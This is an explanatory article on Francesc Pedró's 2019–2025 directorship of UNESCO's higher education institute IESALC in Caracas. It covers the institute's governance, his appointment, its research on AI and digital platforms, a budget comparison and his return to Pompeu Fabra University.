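In May 2019, Pedró left UNESCO's headquarters in Paris to direct IESALC in Caracas. In Paris he had run one section of a division and worked mostly on schools. At IESALC he ran an institute with its own board and budget. It worked on universities, which he knew from his management posts at UOC and UPF and from writing *Fauna académica*.

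### Mandate and governing board

IESALC began as a regional centre called CRESALC, which UNESCO turned into an institute under statutes dating from 1998. The current statutes, revised in 2021, are in UNESCO's *Informe de la Comisión de Educación (ED)* (2021), a report to the General Conference of member states. The institute's mission is to help develop higher education in Latin America and the Caribbean. Its tasks include doing research that governments can use in planning, advising countries that ask for help with reforms, encouraging regional conferences, and supporting the evaluation and accreditation of universities.

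IESALC is also the secretariat of the regional convention on the recognition of degrees. Such conventions make it easier for someone with a degree from one country to study or work in another. The latest regional convention and a global one both date from 2019, so Pedró took over just as this work was growing.

The governing board has nine unpaid members. Six represent governments: three from Latin America, two from the Caribbean Community (CARICOM), and one from Venezuela as the host country. UNESCO's director-general appoints the other three as individuals, after consulting the region's councils of university rectors. Members serve for four years and cannot serve two terms in a row. The board meets at least once a year to set general policy, adopt the budget and approve the director's annual report. The director acts as its secretary and joins its debates but has no vote.

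IESALC's statutes grant it "intellectual, administrative and functional autonomy", but it is part of UNESCO, and everything it does must conform to the decisions of the General Conference and the Executive Board. The director-general chooses the director and only has to consult the institute's board, where governments hold two-thirds of the seats. The board of the UNESCO Institute for Statistics, by contrast, recommends a candidate, and its members sit in a personal capacity.

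Venezuela has a guaranteed seat and provides the institute's premises free of charge, according to UNESCO's *Draft Programme and Budget for 2024-2025 (42 C/5)* (2023). The institute studies the region's universities, and its staff might find it awkward to criticise Venezuela's, although Venezuela is only one member in nine and cannot decide the programme alone.

### Appointment

In 2018, UNESCO's director-general, Audrey Azoulay, advertised the post to member states in a letter and vacancy notice, *Director, International Institute for Higher Education in Latin America and the Caribbean*. The job was graded D-1, a senior UN management rank, and paid $168,322 a year. The director would lead the institute's programme and staff, plan and manage its budget, recruit people, raise money and represent the institute to education ministries and donors.

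The director worked under the direct supervision of UNESCO's assistant director-general for education in Paris, but also had to follow the policies of the board, which was made up mostly of governments. The board's role is described as "guidance" in the English notice and as supervision in the French version.

UNESCO offered a two-year contract, renewable up to a limit of almost certainly six years. UNESCO's French notice and the 2021 statutes both give six. A scanned copy of the English notice appears to give five, but other characters in the scan are garbled, including a digit in the salary.

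Candidates needed at least fifteen years of relevant experience, including several in senior management, and a record of raising money. They also needed excellent English, but only a good working knowledge of Spanish. UNESCO preferred someone with a doctorate in education and experience of both higher education and the UN system, and Pedró had all three.

He was a less obvious choice in that Azoulay had asked governments to encourage women to apply and to help UNESCO improve the geographical balance of its staff. Spain already had more staff than its target range, according to a list attached to her letter. Applications closed on 30 September 2018, and Pedró took office about seven months later.

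### The institute's work under Pedró

On his management page at Universitat Pompeu Fabra, Pedró says that he repositioned IESALC as "a global authority on higher education policy". UNESCO's member states wanted the institute to move in this direction. In November 2021 the General Conference's education commission recommended three priorities for the institute's next two years. The first two, bringing universities together and monitoring the convention on degrees, were regional. The third was to make the institute more relevant worldwide, since it was UNESCO's only specialised institute for higher education.

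UNESCO proposed the same three priorities for 2024 and 2025. These priorities confirm that IESALC had a global role during most of Pedró's term, but not that this role was his idea or that IESALC became an authority.

The institute kept the rules of a regional body. All six governments on its board still came from Latin America and the Caribbean, so they oversaw work intended for countries that had no seat. The statutes also call for a proportional distribution of professional staff from Latin America and CARICOM, but Pedró says he recruited from every UNESCO region. The rule may concern only the balance between those two groups, in which case recruiting from other regions would not break it.

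UNESCO held its World Higher Education Conference in Barcelona, Pedró's home city, on 18–20 May 2022. Specialists and university leaders discussed what higher education had to do by 2030 to meet SDG 4. The European Association for International Education (2022) interviewed him for a podcast, *Francesc Pedró: Insights from UNESCO*, to explain the conference to its members. The interview also covered the changes universities would need to make and the benefits and drawbacks of university rankings. Late in his term, on 10 December 2024, ministers and senior officials issued a declaration in Montevideo.

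Much of his own research in these years was about digital technology. The pandemic began less than a year after he took office, and he says on his Universitat Pompeu Fabra research page that he led studies of the digital transformation of higher education during and after it. In 2021 he was due to speak at RedCLARA's online conference for the people who run Latin American universities' computer systems.

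He names two articles from this work. The first, *Applications of Artificial Intelligence to Higher Education* (2020), followed his UNESCO paper on AI in education. He describes it as an analysis of what AI could do for universities and of the ethical problems it raised, and considers it one of the first systematic treatments of the subject in Latin America.

*The Platformization of Higher Education* (2023) is about universities' growing dependence on digital platforms, the online systems they use to teach and deal with students. Pedró's main point is that platforms, besides delivering existing courses, change how universities offer their courses, how people teach and learn, and how institutions, teachers and students relate to one another. He had worked with an early version of this arrangement at UOC, where all teaching went through the Virtual Campus.

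Emma Sabzalieva and Arianna Valentini wrote the institute's best-known publication on AI, a short guide to ChatGPT in higher education. It came out in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released the chatbot. Pedró was the institute's director at the time but did not co-write the guide.

### Funding

Pedró also says he tripled the institute's funding. He does not give the amounts, the years he is comparing or the type of funding, so the claim is hard to check. UNESCO's planned budget for 2022 and 2023, near the middle of his term, gives an idea of the institute's size.

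| UNESCO education institute | Planned budget, 2022–23 ($ million) | From UNESCO's regular budget ($ million) | Regular share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educational planning (IIEP) | 55.0 | 4.3 | 8% |
| Curriculum (IBE) | 19.0 | 4.0 | 21% |
| Capacity-building in Africa (IICBA) | 14.3 | 2.0 | 14% |
| Lifelong learning (UIL) | 13.0 | 1.6 | 12% |
| Peace and sustainable development (MGIEP) | 7.9 | 0.5 | 6% |
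| Higher education (IESALC) | 2.7 | 1.7 | 63% |
| Information technologies (IITE) | 2.6 | 0.7 | 28% |

The regular budget comes from the contributions that all member states have to pay. IESALC's share of it was in line with that of larger institutes, but it had little money from other sources, such as donations and fees for services. It expected exactly $1 million from these over two years, the smallest sum among the seven institutes, and the round number looks more like a target than a total of signed agreements. IESALC's regular allocation was also small, since two years of the director's advertised salary would amount to about a fifth of it.

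If Pedró means the whole budget tripled from this level, it would have reached about $8 million, roughly the budget of the institute for peace and sustainable development. If he means only outside funding, he would have had to raise about $3 million over two years, which is much easier to believe. He may also be counting from a lower figure in 2019.

After the United States rejoined UNESCO in 2023, the organization proposed raising its regular budget for 2024 and 2025 by 28%, from $534.6 million to $685.4 million. If IESALC's funding grew, some of the growth may have come from this increase rather than from Pedró's fundraising. But an increase of this size could hardly have tripled the institute's funding. Even UNESCO's oceanographic commission, which member states had singled out for more money, was due to receive only 87% more from the regular budget.

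### The Central America office and a UN inspection

Pedró was also acting director of UNESCO's office for Central America, which worked in five countries. He writes on his management page that he oversaw its operations, worked with other UN agencies and learned to make quick decisions under pressure. He gives no dates, but he mentions the post alongside his work at IESALC, so he probably held it during those years.

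Biographical notices from 2021 and June 2022 don't mention it, but this is only weak evidence for a later date, because his current staff notice at Pompeu Fabra University doesn't mention it either.

The Joint Inspection Unit, the UN's independent inspectors, collected evidence on UNESCO's management between April and August 2025, in Pedró's last months as director. In *Review of management and administration*, Goitsemang (2026) found poor coordination between headquarters, the field offices and the "category 1" institutes, which are part of UNESCO itself and include IESALC. This led to duplicated work, fragmented impact and "mission drift". The inspectors surveyed the institutes and spoke to 149 people, but they visited only Paris and Dakar, not Caracas.

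The review's main findings are about the institutes in general and do not single out IESALC. UNESCO's member states had asked for this regional institute to take on a worldwide role, so its expansion does not seem to be mission drift. Duplication seems a more serious risk, because UNESCO's headquarters also runs education programmes worldwide.

Goitsemang also found that voluntary contributions had become essential to keeping UNESCO running. This makes Pedró's claim about funding more important, because IESALC had started far behind the other institutes in raising outside money.

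### Departure and return to Pompeu Fabra University

In June 2025 UNESCO was looking for a new director. *Vacantes para puestos directivos y de alto nivel* (2025), a list of senior vacancies from the Spanish foreign ministry's Unidad de Funcionarios Internacionales, includes the post, again at D-1 grade, with a deadline of 30 June. Pedró had taken office in May 2019, so he had by then reached the six-year limit.

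The limit is the most likely reason for his departure, but neither UNESCO's advertisement nor his own account confirms it. In 2025 he also turned 65, the normal retirement age for UN staff. Either reason would make his departure routine.

He then returned to his chair at Pompeu Fabra University. According to his teaching page there, he teaches undergraduates how education relates to employment and teaches graduate students about education policy. He uses cases from his years in international organisations to show how theory applies to real decisions.

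He also wants to use AI in his classes to make learning deeper and more personal, while preparing future policymakers and analysts to use it responsibly. This sounds more hopeful than his 2017 book, in which he found that most classroom technology had made little difference. But he still holds that digital tools should serve a clear teaching purpose. He offers no results from his own courses and leaves his students to judge whether they learn more.

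Pedró remains connected to UNESCO as chair of the UNESCO Center for University Pedagogies, an international initiative to help university teachers in the Global South teach better. Its aim is similar to that of the support for schoolteachers he recommended in 2017.

He leads a research programme on possible futures for schools and universities, which covers how population change, technology and the demand for labour are reshaping them. He also continues to study how governments can help schools and universities innovate, and how universities in richer and poorer countries work together. His method is still comparative, combining the large databases of the OECD and the UNESCO Institute for Statistics with case studies and policy analysis.

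### IESALC after 2025

In November 2025, UNESCO's General Conference in Samarkand elected Cuba, Uruguay, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines to IESALC's board until 2029 (Prensa Latina, *Cuba elected member of UNESCO Governing Councils*, 2025). They joined Brazil, Grenada and Venezuela. The board still represents only Latin America and the Caribbean, although the institute's largest recent publication is global in scope.

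The institute published its *Higher Education Global Trends Report* on 12 May 2026. The report covers access, equity, governance, funding, digital change, student mobility and academic freedom, according to *New UNESCO IESALC publication* (2026), a notice from the International Association of Universities.

The institute launched the report at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris and held a workshop the next morning on how countries can collect and use better data about their universities. *UNESCO IESALC Invitation*, from INQAAHE, an international network of quality assurance agencies, says that most of the report's data came from the UNESCO Higher Education Policy Observatory. The observatory combines information about national policies with official statistics from nearly 150 countries. The report appeared about a year after Pedró left, but some of the work on it probably began while he was director.

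UNESCO's finances have become less secure since then. The General Conference capped the regular budget for 2026 and 2027 at $610 million. It also asked for a plan to spend only $534.6 million if the countries leaving UNESCO did not pay their 2026 contributions, according to a budget paper from UNESCO's Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission. The lower figure would return the budget to its 2022–23 level, before the United States rejoined. How much IESALC would lose depends on how UNESCO divides the cuts and on how much outside money the institute now has. In 2022 and 2023 it was the only one of the seven education institutes that expected more than half of its money from the regular budget.
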